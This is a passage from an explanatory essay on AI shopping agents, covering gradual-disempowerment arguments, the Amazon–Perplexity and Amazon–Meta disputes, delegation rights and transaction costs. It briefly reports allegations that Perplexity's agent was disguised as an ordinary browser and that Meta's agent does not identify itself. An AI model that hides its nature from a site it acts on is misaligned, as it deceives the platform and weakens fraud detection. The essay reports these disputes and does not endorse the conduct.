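Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to take it. In their view, economies serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer economies deliberately by boycotting companies, striking or buying goods that match their values. More importantly, economies have always needed people's work and judgement. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work about 60%. Companies sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with.

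If AI replaces most human work, people earn less in wages and so have less influence as buyers. AI systems may also take over spending decisions, including which suppliers a firm uses and which products a household sees. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed this up, because firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive. People would also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace.

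Handing over economic decisions to AI could lead to either of two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people would live comfortably but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they would struggle to afford basics such as food because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

Routine purchasing is a minor part of this argument, which depends mainly on wages. A family whose agent buys the groceries still has its income, and sellers still compete for it. The point about competition applies more directly to firms, but by the break-even rule, a firm that keeps a worthwhile review is better off than a rival that drops it. Competition should therefore lead firms to keep those reviews and drop the ones that mainly benefit somebody else, such as a check for underpayments to suppliers.

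In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic argument. He argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies and machines and receive their income, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He expects economic power to become concentrated in a small group of people, and thinks it much less likely that everyone will lose it. He also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss, because a system that reliably did what people wanted could give them more effective control of events than they have now. He adds that because the change would be gradual, people could respond as problems appeared.

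Davidson accepts that his reply is less reassuring for someone who lives on wages and owns nothing. But his point about effective control fits routine purchasing well. A shopper who wants the lowest price but has no time to compare 20 shops gets closer to it with a good agent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse, but none from people who notice what is happening, object and organise against it. His evidence is historical analogy, which shows that people have resisted new technologies but not that they will succeed this time. His objection is weaker for routine payments than for lost jobs, because people must notice a change before they can resist it, and tolls rose for years after drivers stopped noticing what they paid.

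### Whom does a shopping agent serve?

A shopping agent's loyalty is less clear than a housekeeper's, because the company that provides the agent can change it overnight and may earn money from sellers. If many people use the same agent, its provider gains influence that no single shopper had. Suppose 40% of buyers use one agent, and an update raises its chance of picking a certain watch from 25% to 45%, a 20-point gap as wide as the one Allouah and colleagues found between models. The watch gains eight percentage points of the whole market (0.4 × 20), even though buyers' preferences haven't changed.

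Shops also have a stake in whether customers or their agents choose what to buy. Amazon's advertising business took in $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Enders Analysis figures cited by Digiday. eMarketer says that advertisements on Amazon's site lose visibility, and perhaps value, when agents shop for customers, and that Amazon may also learn less about those customers. The models that Allouah and colleagues tested were, if anything, less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" label.

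### May a shop turn an agent away?

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Bloomberg's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a person and for refusing to stop. Amazon also said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity answered that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising".

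A federal judge barred Perplexity's Comet shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused that order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law, because Comet's users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, through an agent they directed (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling was still in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues.

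The court treated the agent as an extension of its user, much as contract law does. This approach makes users responsible for an agent's mistakes, but in this case it worked in their favour.

The August ruling did not give shopping agents a right to enter online shops. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, saying in a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. A shop that can detect an agent can block it without going to court. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Amazon could still sue over its terms of service, since the ruling concerned only anti-hacking law.

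Amazon's stated reasons are that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and can open pages such as order histories. Meta replies that Muse can use a password without seeing it and asks the user before sensitive actions, and that a second agent checks whatever it sends. Amazon has a fair point about identification, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a person will find fraud harder to spot. But Amazon wants other companies' agents to ask permission first, while holding its own tool to a looser standard. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, who found that Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her on behalf of its customers, some of whom then complained. Amazon says this tool identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

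Amazon may not block shopping agents permanently. eMarketer reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained in late 2025 that agents often got prices and delivery dates wrong, but expected Amazon to work with them eventually. Walmart already lets customers give an agent its own profile. Until Amazon does something similar, a blocked agent advertised as finding the best price can't include the largest online shop in the United States in its search.

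### A right to send an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an agent may use a user's account. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have software do what the user could already do by hand on their account. The user must be able to withdraw permission, the account stays in the user's name, and the agent gets no powers that the user lacks. This right is narrower than a general freedom to copy a site's data or run any program on it.

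One model covers three arrangements for deciding whether an agent can use a platform. In it, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they know how they will divide the gains. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also demand a share after others have invested. Suppose a provider could spend $6 million making its agent work well on a shopping site, for a result worth $10 million. If the platform can threaten to block the agent and take half, the provider expects only $5 million and doesn't invest. If the user decides, the platform can't make that threat, but the provider has less reason to be careful. It might save $1 million on security even if this caused $3 million of harm to the platform and its other customers.

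Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, certified delegation. A platform couldn't block an agent that met set standards for permission, record-keeping, security and use of data, but it could refuse any other. In their simulations this wastes less value than either alternative, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the result isn't an estimate for Amazon or any other company. If Amazon wrote the standards, it could set them so that few rivals passed, and if they were expensive to meet, only companies as large as Meta could afford to.

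How much power a platform should have to refuse agents may depend on the service. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping, where the user benefits and the platform bears risks such as heavier traffic and weaker fraud detection, with messaging apps, where an agent would also read other people's messages without their permission. That is a good reason to give messaging platforms more of this power than shops.

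### When searching costs almost nothing

If agents can enter most shops, they could make markets more competitive. Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a seller, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep to them. A shop can charge more than its rivals by roughly what it costs a customer to look elsewhere. If checking another shop takes five minutes and the customer values their time at $15 an hour, the shop can charge about $1.25 more, or 14% of the price of a $9 box of washing powder. If an agent can check for one cent, the shop can charge only about one cent more.

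This works only if agents shop around. Those in Microsoft's simulated market contacted few businesses and tended to accept the first offer. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. When enquiries are free, agents may send too many, and a builder who used to quote for five jobs to win one may have to answer 500 enquiries. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees that appear only at the checkout.

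Shahidi and colleagues think much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that Amazon provides can make sellers on Amazon compete with each other, but it puts little pressure on Amazon itself. An agent that also checks Walmart puts more pressure on Amazon, which gives Amazon a reason to block it. Even when shops compete, shoppers may not get the savings. If nearly everyone used the same agent, its provider could charge shops a commission of close to $1.25 a box, and the washing powder would cost about as much as before.
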